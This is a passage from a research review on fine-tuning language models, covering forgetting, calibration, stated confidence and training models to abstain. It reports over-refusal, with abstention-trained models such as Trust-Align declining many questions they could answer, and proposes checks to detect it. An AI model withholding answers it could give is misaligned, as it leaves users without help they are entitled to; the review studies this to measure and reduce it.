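2. The step moves the weights by η times the batch's gradient *g*. The resulting change in an old answer's log probability is at most a constant times η‖*g*‖, plus a smaller term in η²‖*g*‖².
3. The gradient can be long only if the loss is high. At the logits, it equals the model's probabilities minus the target probabilities. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the sum of these differences to √(2*L*).

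If the model gives the right token a probability of 50%, for example, the loss is 0.69, the differences add up to 1.0, and the bound is 1.18. At 99%, the differences add up to 0.02 and the bound is 0.14, so the bound is loose once the model has learned an example.

The theorem assumes that the inputs and weights stay within a bounded region and that the network's activation functions are smooth. These mild assumptions guarantee that the constants exist, but the constants could be large. The bound also describes the worst case, so a step can do much less harm if, for example, the new task's gradient is perpendicular to the old task's. A small step then does almost no harm, even when the loss is high.

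### The schedule

To keep the main term constant, the learning rate should be inversely proportional to the square root of the loss. FINCH uses

$$\eta = \min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L+\varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and η_max is a cap, set at 0.00005. A loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a loss of 1. If η_base is 0.00001, the rate reaches the cap when the loss has fallen to 0.04.

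*L̄* is a moving average that takes 90% of its value from the previous average and 10% from the current batch's loss. If the loss jumps from 1 to 4 on one batch, the average rises only to 1.3, and the learning rate falls by 12% instead of the 50% it would fall without averaging. FINCH's learning rate therefore depends more on the overall trend in the loss than on the difficulty of each batch.

The theorem concerns plain gradient steps, but the experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. With AdamW, a gradient ten times as long doesn't make the step ten times as long, so the link between high loss and large steps is much weaker. This probably explains why limiting the gradient's length hardly helped. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average drop in general test scores only from 9.6 to 8.3 points. Changing the learning rate,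 however, directly changes the size of AdamW's steps. In practice, FINCH starts with a low learning rate and raises it as the model learns, whereas the usual schedule raises it briefly and then lowers it. A fixed schedule with the same rising shape might work just as well.

### General ability and confidence

The researchers trained on 90% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and tested on reworded versions with several false options. The Brier score again measures the model's stated confidence on TruthfulQA. Four of the methods they compared reduce the influence of text the model predicts poorly. FLOW gives less weight to whole examples with high loss, and TALR and DFT do the same for tokens with low probability. Masking ignores tokens with a loss above 2.5, or a probability below about 8%.

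| Method | Accuracy on new facts (%) | Change on general tests | Change on TruthfulQA | Change in Brier score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| Penalty on weight change | 83.5 | −5.4 | −12.0 | +13.6 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | −8.0 | −11.7 | +12.8 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | −5.4 | +12.7 |
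| DFT | 55.8 | −1.1 | −4.9 | +6.7 |
| Masking hard tokens | 53.8 | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

FINCH prevented all of the average decline on general tests but only 38% of the rise in the Brier score. The Brier score rose least with masking, but the model was hardly better at the new task than before training. With a higher threshold, the model learned more but forgot roughly as much as with ordinary fine-tuning.

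A rough calculation suggests that FINCH preserved the model's accuracy better than its confidence estimates. Suppose the model always states a confidence of 95%. Each point of accuracy it loses then adds 0.9 points to its Brier score. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.9 points, which would account for 12.5 points of the 14.7-point rise in Brier score. FINCH lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, which would account for 2.3 points of its 9.1-point rise, so most of that rise must come from worse confidence estimates. This split is approximate because the researchers tested accuracy and stated confidence separately.

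FINCH's schedule may contribute to the remaining damage to calibration. In Wang and colleagues' CogCalib experiments, confidence kept rising after accuracy had leveled off. FINCH uses its highest learning rate in that phase, when the training loss is low. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple test would be to lower FINCH's cap or stop training once accuracy levels off.

The other two tasks also show that forgetting and miscalibration can come apart:

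| Method (Qwen3-4B) | Chemistry: general tests | Chemistry: Brier | Galician: general tests | Galician: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −10.9 | +1.4 | −14.3 | +6.2 |
| LoRA | −2.1 | +5.2 | −13.4 | +12.7 |
| Penalty on weight change | −11.0 | +6.7 | −18.6 | +5.7 |
| Masking hard tokens | +0.4 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +12.3 |
| FINCH | −1.6 | +2.6 | −2.4 | +3.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry lowered the model's general test scores by almost 11 points but barely changed its Brier score. Masking on Galician barely changed the general test scores but raised the Brier score. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, FINCH gave slightly worse confidence estimates on chemistry and better ones on Galician. Across all three tasks, FINCH raised the Brier score by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 7.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

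Some of the forgetting is also a change in how much the model writes. After ordinary fine-tuning on the author facts, its average reply on IFEval, a test of instruction following, shrank from 1,721 characters to 572. Shorter replies satisfy fewer instructions even if the model knows as much as before.

Small differences between Brier scores are weak evidence here because the researchers measured confidence for only one model. They also chose each checkpoint by its accuracy on the new task. This matters because *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that the quality of confidence scores can change sharply from one epoch to the next.

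### Small fixed learning rates

A simpler method is to use a low learning rate throughout training. Prashant and colleagues used the highest rate that kept the average drop in general test scores below 2 points. On the author facts, Qwen reached only 65.8% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was smaller on tasks that required less memorizing. Qwen scored 56.7% on chemistry instead of 62.5%, and Llama-3-8B's Galician matched or beat the original model's in 94% of comparisons instead of 97%. The strict limit on forgetting excluded intermediate rates, which might have balanced learning and forgetting better.

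Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same trade-off in models trained on their own correct answers. A learning rate of 0.00001 caused less forgetting than 0.0001, but models trained at the lower rate didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports less forgetting at small learning rates. At a rate of 0.000005, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average on general tests fell only from 66.9 to 64.2 after maths training, whereas a rate four times higher caused severe forgetting. After training on code at the small rate, the average rose from 68.9 to 71.5. Small steps may have been enough because the model already had much of the knowledge and skill these tasks need. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) reports that,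 on synthetic maths problems, keeping the model's outputs close to a moving anchor preserved more general ability than a low learning rate did, at similar accuracy on the task.

None of these results includes a calibration score for the small learning rates. Small steps should slow logit growth, but training for longer to make up for them gives the logits more time to grow.

### Learning less from confident conflicts

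A model may give a token low probability because it is unsure what comes next or because it is confident in a different token. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case a confident conflict and argues that it causes most forgetting. For example, the model may confidently expect "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". Masking high-loss tokens does not distinguish between the two cases, so it also removes new facts about which the model has no firm expectation.

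EAFT multiplies each token's loss by a weight, which is the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens divided by the maximum possible entropy, log 20 ≈ 3.0. If the model gives one token 98% and another 2%, the entropy is 0.098 and the weight is 0.033. If it gives five tokens 20% each, the weight is 0.54, about 16 times as large.

The table gives the average score on three maths tests and, in brackets, the change on three general tests.

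| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a KL penalty | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 | 69.4 (−4.6) | 69.0 (−1.5) | 69.3 (−1.0) |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 (−6.0) | 36.7 (−6.1) | 39.4 (−3.9) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 | 66.5 (−3.2) | 53.6 (−3.9) | 65.5 (−1.1) |

The 32-billion-parameter model provides the best evidence, because it had the most to learn. EAFT kept nearly all of the model's gain in maths and avoided about two thirds of the loss elsewhere. The Qwen3-4B result is less informative, since no method improved that model's maths much.

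Diao and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration, and EAFT could improve or worsen calibration. When the model puts nearly all its probability on the correct token, the weight falls towards zero, which should slow logit growth. But the weight is just as small when that probability is on a wrong token, so EAFT also suppresses the training signal that would correct a confident error.

### Training on the model's own answers

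Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on answers that someone else wrote. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it generates itself, so it already assigns fairly high probability to the text it trains on. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, raising the probability of answers that earn a reward.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two approaches on maths, chemistry and software tool use. When both reached similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's general ability. They attribute this to the model staying closer to the original, as measured by KL divergence, which they had found to predict forgetting. In their small image network, changes in the activations explained only about half of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL divergence did.

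An example shows why on-policy training stays closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the model gives 30% to the first, 10% to the second and 60% to a wrong one. On-policy training that rewards every correct sample and discards the rest moves the acceptable answers to 75% and 25%, which keeps their three-to-one ratio. The KL divergence from the original distribution is log 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If the training data contain only the second answer, supervised fine-tuning moves that answer to 100%, and the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding wrong samples always gives the closest distribution to the original that contains only correct answers.

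Supervised training can also keep the model close to the original if the labels are chosen for that purpose. In the image task, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the original model's probabilities. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so the penalty wasn't what prevented forgetting. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused substantial forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch greatly reduced it, and took less computing than generating them at every step.

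Neither paper measured calibration, and a model that forgets less may still become poorly calibrated. In the example, the wrong answer's probability falls from 60% to zero even in the closest solution. The model learns to be certain on its training questions and may carry that certainty over to questions it gets wrong. A later section discusses how the reward can change this.

### When the teacher has seen the answer

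*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends on-policy training to tasks without a reward. Its method, SDFT, uses two versions of one model, a teacher and a student. Both are given the question, but only the teacher is also given a worked answer. The student generates a reply, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, as in CaRot.

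On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without a worked answer and 100% with one. The model given the worked answer served as the teacher. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning, so the student learned from a target that was accurate and close to its own behavior.

The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025. After SDFT, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. In chemistry, tool use and medicine, SDFT improved the model's skill without a significant loss of general ability. SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of ordinary fine-tuning. It also did worse than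 ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, which couldn't make good use of the worked answers.

These experiments measured accuracy and forgetting. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) then measured stated confidence before and after SDFT. Its ranking score is the probability that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as failures, so a model that always states 100% confidence scores 0, although its AUROC would be 0.5.

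| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE (%) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0 → 49.1 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 58.7 → 48.6 | 0.31 → 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7 → 67.6 | 97.1 → 99.6 | 32.4 → 32.1 | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8 → 45.2 | 83.1 → 88.2 | 49.2 → 42.9 | 0.49 → 0.40 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4 → 67.6 | 91.1 → 98.1 | 36.7 → 30.4 | 0.35 → 0.50 |

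Zhang and colleagues conclude that SDFT makes overconfidence worse, but their figures only partly support this. Average confidence rose every time, but accuracy usually rose more, so ECE fell. The clearest damage was in tool use, where Qwen gave nearly every answer with almost the same confidence. They also describe a collapse when the model trained on tool use answered chemistry questions, with an ECE of 59.9%, but the original model's ECE on science questions was already 58.7%.

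Even so, their explanation for the rising confidence is convincing. A teacher given the answer is justified in having high confidence, but the student learns to copy that confidence without having the answer. If the student alone would be right 40% of the time, its confidence should be 40%, whatever the teacher's is.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in written reasoning. They counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in a model's replies to hard maths problems. The average fell from 182.5 per reply to 8.8 when the model was given a full solution. Much of the fall came from shorter replies, but the words also became about two thirds less frequent per thousand tokens.

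They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct solutions. Its score on AIME24, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the solutions unaided, and to 20.2% when it had seen the answer before writing them. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar loss when models trained on correct solutions they had been instructed to write without any doubt. One model's accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and another's from 16.7% to 3.3%. Both papers counted expressions of doubt or measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the models still expressed doubt where they were more likely to be wrong.

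Zhang and colleagues' remedy keeps the teacher's guidance on how to solve the problem but replaces the teacher's confidence. The student attempts each training question several times and learns to state the share of correct attempts as its confidence. For Qwen's tool use, this lowered ECE from 32.1% to 22.8% and raised the ranking score from 0.09 to 0.56 and accuracy from 67.6% to 70.6%.

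## Training on "I don't know" and stated confidence

A developer can change the training data instead of the training method, by writing "I don't know" or a confidence figure into some of the target answers. This usually makes a model decline more of the questions it can't answer. But a model that became more reluctant to answer anything would also decline more of those questions, so a fair test must also count the questions it declined but could have answered.

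### R-tuning

Kang and colleagues found that "I don't know" labels work only on questions that are unfamiliar to the model, so a developer has to find out which those are. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this in two steps:

1. They asked the original model every training question once and compared its answer with the right one.
2. They kept the right answer as the target but added a follow-up asking whether the model was sure. The target reply was "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

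Many later papers use a variant that replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong with "I don't know." R-tuning needs labeled questions, one trial answer from the model to each question, and an ordinary fine-tuning run. It doesn't need the model's internal probabilities, so it can work through a commercial fine-tuning service.

In tests on early LLaMA models, R-tuned models declined 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions in three datasets, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. An overly cautious model could also get these results. A better measure is average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the share of correct answers above each cutoff. On MMLU subjects left out of training, average precision rose from 67.4% to 77.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model. On unfamiliar topics in another dataset, however, it fell from 78.1% to 74.6% for the 7-billion-parameter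 model. R-tuning also preserved few refusals in the SEAT tests, where all the training facts were new.

### Wrong and outdated labels

A single trial answer is a noisy test of whether a model knows something. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random would be labelled "sure" a quarter of the time. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) uses a stricter rule and counts an answer as known only if all ten sampled replies are right. But a model that gets a question right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of giving ten right replies, so about two thirds of such questions would be labelled "I don't know". Training with a stricter threshold therefore makes the model more cautious.

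Labels can also become outdated during training because they describe the original model. Fine-tuning may help the model answer questions it used to miss, and the data then train it to decline questions it can now answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes this "dynamic conflict" as a significant cause of over-refusal. In a trial run, Llama3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on the MMLU questions it answered most reliably. Its accuracy rose on 69% of the questions it had originally answered correctly less than half the time. It may still have answered some of these wrong more often than right, so the share of outdated labels was probably lower.

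An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the model's activations to avoid borderline cases. They trained a linear classifier on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict from the activations *x* whether the model would answer correctly. They then measured how far each remaining question was from the classifier's boundary:

$$d(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

They kept only the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary and labeled each one "known" or "unknown" according to the side it was on.

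The table shows two F1 scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The answering score combines the share of originally correct answers that the model still gives with the share of its answers that are correct. The declining score combines the share of originally missed questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are on those questions. All the fine-tuned models were trained on TriviaQA, so the other two datasets test transfer.

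| Method | TriviaQA: answering | TriviaQA: declining | Natural Questions: answering | Natural Questions: declining | SciQ: answering | SciQ: declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking the model to abstain when unsure | 78.7 | 35.3 | 61.4 | 56.3 | 83.3 | 5.6 |
| R-tuning | 77.3 | 71.6 | 47.0 | 78.1 | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Labels from the classifier | 78.8 | 72.8 | 51.6 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 53.4 |
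| Labels from the classifier, borderline cases removed | 80.9 | 73.7 | 54.0 | 78.4 | 81.9 | 58.5 |

On TriviaQA, R-tuning doubled the declining score with almost no loss in the answering score. On SciQ and Natural Questions, it also lowered the answering score by more than 13 points, so the model had become too cautious on unfamiliar sources. The classifier's labels recovered most of that loss on SciQ but only a third on Natural Questions. Removing borderline cases helped a little more. With Qwen3-8B, the full method's combined score was only 0.5 to 2.9 points above R-tuning's.

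### A special token for missing knowledge

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a new token to the vocabulary and taught the model to use it where it would otherwise make a mistake. Their method continues pretraining on general text, so it needs no labeled questions. When the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, the new token takes a share λ of the target probability and the right token keeps the rest:

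$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" 50% and "France" 20%. Then λ is 0.3, and the target is 70% "France" and 30% "I don't know". The "I don't know" token never gets more than half of the target, but it can still become the model's most likely output because it is the same token in every context, while the right word varies.

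λ is largest when the model is confidently wrong, even though the paper calls it an uncertainty factor. If the model gives the top token a probability of 90% and the correct token 1%, λ is 0.49. If it spreads probability over many tokens, giving the top one 10% and the correct one 8%, λ is only 0.10.

A penalty discourages the new token when the model's top prediction is right. Without this penalty and the limit of one half, the model learned to predict "I don't know" almost everywhere. Even with both, training failed for the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters.

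For Mistral-7B, the published precision and recall imply these results:

| Test | Version | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Original | 52.0 | 48.0 | 0 |
| | With the new token | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| PopQA, facts of varying popularity | Original | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| | With the new token | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

On TriviaQA, the model lost no right answers overall. On PopQA, it lost over 40% of them.

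The original model did nearly as well without this training when Cohen and colleagues sampled several answers and accepted one only if more than half agreed in meaning. Its F1 was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than the trained model's on the five factual tests. Training therefore mostly taught the model to express in one reply an uncertainty that repeated sampling could already detect. Answering once takes less compute than sampling repeatedly, but the training requires about a billion tokens of text and access to the model's weights. The "I don't know" token also appears too often in longer writing, and Cohen and colleagues had to suppress it when testing summaries.

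### Training a model to state its confidence

If a model states the probability that its answer is right instead of refusing when unsure, each user can decide how much risk to accept. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to state this probability (*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, 2025). For each training question, they sampled ten answers and recorded the most common answer and its share. They then calculated how often the most common answer was right among all questions with the same share. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, agreement in eight samples out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. The training target was the most common answer followed by the accuracy calculated for its share, with a little random noise.

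The model was trained on its own answers, right or wrong, so nothing in the training pushed it toward more accurate ones. Accuracy rose by about one point, which was not statistically significant. The improvement in discrimination therefore can't be a side effect of better answers.

The researchers trained the model on 2,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K (grade-school maths) and 800 from TriviaQA. In the first three rows below, the model trained on questions from the same dataset it was tested on. In the last three, it trained on all three datasets and was tested on a new subject.

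| Test questions | AUROC, before → after | ECE, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.68 | 61 → 5 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.76 | 75 → 4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.83 | 41 → 8 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.67 → 0.73 | 10 → 18 |
| MetaMedQA, medicine | 0.71 → 0.75 | 23 → 18 |
| LegalBench, law | 0.58 → 0.63 | 33 → 20 |

The initial errors are large partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They filtered both the training and test data, removing many questions on which all ten samples agreed. The remaining questions were harder, which made the model's usual high confidence look worse. This may also explain why ECE rose on TruthfulQA, where they kept every question, since a model trained on unusually hard questions may be underconfident on ordinary ones.

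The rise in AUROC is more important, because temperature scaling can't produce it. In a further experiment that used the raw agreement shares as targets, AUROC was about the same, but ECE was 23% to 40% instead of 4% to 8%. The model could therefore learn which answers were less reliable from its own consistency, but it needed the accuracy data to learn how much confidence to state.

Steyvers and colleagues also asked the model which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either stated confidence or these comparisons alone didn't improve the other, though it should have if the model had learned a general sense of its own limits. Training on both together improved both, and lowered the average ECE for stated confidence on the three new subjects by a further 4 points. With Llama-3.1-70B, joint training also improved stated confidence, but the model did worse on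 comparisons than it did after training on comparisons alone.

### Better judgment or only more caution?

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Its benchmark has 700 questions about the video game Minecraft that the game's wiki could answer by March 31, 2025, and 300 about features that the wiki covered only after that date. For each question, the model received five passages from the older version of the wiki and could also use its own knowledge. On the 300 unanswerable questions, an answer counted as correct abstention only if the model said it lacked the information, not if it claimed that a new item doesn't exist.

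| Model | Correct abstention (%) | Answerable questions attempted (%) | Accuracy on all answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0 | 96 | 57.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B, trained from it | 89.7 | 43 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7 | 98 | 49.1 |
| Trust-Align 3B, trained from it | 89.3 | 44 | 22.7 |
| Abstain-R1 3B, also trained from it | 87.7 | 73 | 44.9 |

(The attempt rates for the two original models follow from their published accuracies.)

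Trust-Align 7B declined 401 of the answerable questions and attempted the other 299. The declined questions were somewhat harder, but its original model still got 52% of them right, compared with about 65%, by subtraction, of those Trust-Align attempted. Thakur and colleagues also compared the three models with 40 configurations of 27 others and concluded that training had moved them along the usual trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving it.

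The test is slightly unfair to Trust-Align, which learned to decline whenever the supplied documents don't contain the answer. But the search returned the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so that rule would justify declining only about 9% of them, and Trust-Align declined 57%. Much of the change in Abstain-R1 came from its prompt. With the same prompt, the original 3-billion-parameter model already abstained correctly on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones.

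The form of a question can also cause refusals. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three recent commercial models on true-or-false logic problems. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. They chose a meaningless third option, such as "Cerulean", nearly as often. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

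When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. Guessing alone would get half right, so if they solved some and guessed the rest, they solved about a third. They had chosen "Unknown" far more often when it was the right answer, so their refusals carried some information. In the Gemma family, instruction tuning increased unnecessary refusals in small models but hardly at all in the largest. Ling and colleagues suggest that training data use the same reply for problems that nobody could answer and problems that are merely hard for the model.

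### Using such examples in a fine-tuning run

Refusal examples make most sense when the data contain many questions that the model can't answer and doesn't need to learn. If fine-tuning is meant to teach those answers, replacing them with "I don't know" would defeat the purpose, so the refusal examples should concern other subjects, such as the invented names SEAT uses. The set should also include answerable questions with similar wording, so that the model can't rely on wording alone. Stated confidence is more flexible when an application can use a number, because a developer can change the threshold for declining without retraining. However, Steyvers and colleagues didn't teach the model a new task in the same run, so their gains may not fully carry over to runs that do.

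The evidence doesn't support any particular proportion of refusal examples. Luo and colleagues changed how often models abstained by rewriting only 2.5% of the training answers. One version of R-tuning labels the most uncertain half of the questions "unsure", regardless of how many the model can answer. If it can answer 90% of all the questions, at least four fifths of the "unsure" labels will be wrong. It is safer to test which questions the model can answer, label only the others "unsure", and let the test results determine the proportion. The model should be tested again partway through training so that outdated labels can be replaced.

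Three checks can detect over-refusal:

- Count how many of the questions the original model answered correctly the fine-tuned model now declines. A declining score alone can mislead. R-tuned Llama had a declining score of 96.1 on SimpleQA, a very hard test, but an answering score of only 14.6. If 93% of the questions were beyond the model, declining everything would also score about 96.
- Ask the declined questions again without the option to decline. Accuracy well above chance means that the model is withholding answers it could give.
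- Make the original model decline its least confident answers until it attempts as many questions as the fine-tuned one. If it gets as many right, the training has added caution but no better judgment.

These checks should use the prompt planned for deployment. When Thakur and colleagues told models to answer only from a single supplied passage, the models declined 33% to 78% of answerable questions, compared with 5% to 19% when they could also use their own knowledge.

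## Instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the language models that researchers taught to say "I don't know" were already assistants. Companies turn a pretrained base model into an assistant in stages. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on varied requests paired with good replies. Preference tuning then trains the model to favor the kinds of reply that people preferred. Many models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. This produces reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. Of these stages, only instruction tuning keeps the log loss used in pretraining, which rewards accurate probabilities. The later stages reward replies that people like or that are correct, and a model can produce such replies even if its confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

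### Six base models and their assistants

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with the assistants made from them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The study tested each assistant twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base models and once with the assistant's own chat template, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model.

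| Model | Accuracy, base → assistant with template (%) | ECE, base (%) | ECE, assistant, plain prompt (%) | ECE, assistant with template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
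| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| **Average** | **68.1 → 72.9** | **6.2** | **19.3** | **22.0** |

With the plain prompt, the assistants were 3.7 points more accurate than the base models, but their ECE was 13.1 points higher. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The template therefore explains only a small part of the increase in ECE.

The increase in ECE ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma. The smaller Gemma assistant had an ECE of 42.1% and a Brier score of 0.416. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer 100% confidence would have scored 41.9% and 0.419, so the assistant's confidence was close to 100% on almost every answer. Its right answers may still have had slightly higher probabilities than its wrong ones, in which case temperature scaling would recover some useful confidence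 estimates.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the assistants to judge specific answers. They placed each of a question's four options, one at a time, either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied a good deal. For stated percentages, it was 35 points with the larger Qwen and under 2 with the larger Llama.

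Presenting the model's answer as the user's is an easy way to lower the model's confidence, and it reduced average ECE by 10 to 26 points. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice. Three quarters of the options in this test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. An application would mostly use the model's confidence in the answer it had chosen, which is right more often than these options were.

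The comparison covers all the training between the base model and the released assistant, so it can't show which stage did the damage. Developers could settle this by publishing calibration results after each stage. OpenAI published similar results for GPT-4 in 2023, showing that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the model after reinforcement learning was much less so. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results when they reviewed the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

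### How preference tuning concentrates probability

The data for preference tuning are pairs of replies to the same request, with a label for the one people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference copy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model. If *P* is the share of people who prefer reply 1 to reply 2, both methods have their optimum at

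$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π stands for the tuned model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference copy's. The constant β sets the strength of the KL penalty that keeps π close to π_ref.

Suppose 70% of people prefer reply 1, and the reference copy gives both replies the same probability. With β = 1, the tuned model assigns 70% of the two replies' combined probability to reply 1, matching people's preferences. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the odds become (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and reply 1 gets 99.98%. A moderate majority becomes near certainty even if the preference data are perfect. In practice, most pairs have a single label, so the data often don't record that 30% of people disagreed.

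Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse and argue that it spreads to other tasks. In their account, a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies also puts nearly all of it on one of four answer letters, whether or not that letter is right. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They showed that four preference-tuned models were overconfident, but they had chosen those models partly for their poor calibration. A more direct test would be to vary β and measure whether calibration on multiple-choice questions changes.

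### A calibration-aware loss that repairs

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the four models again, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Their full loss adds a calibration term to the usual log loss. This term is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and a set of targets. Before each pass through the data, the method groups the questions by the model's confidence in its top answer, then uses each group's accuracy as the target for the top answer's probability. If the model is about 95% confident on 200 questions and right on 130 of them, the target for all 200 is 65%.

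The simpler of the two versions leaves this term out because it made little difference, and uses only log loss on the right answer letter. The other version includes the term and also trains the model to predict the question text. The table averages results over the four models. The mixed test drew on the same three question sets as the training data, while ARC-Challenge is a separate set of science questions.

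| Method | Accuracy, mixed test (%) | ECE, mixed test (%) | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge (%) | ECE, ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-tuned model | 57.8 | 17.4 | 68.1 | 11.8 |
| With temperature scaling | 57.8 | 8.0 | 68.1 | 7.6 |
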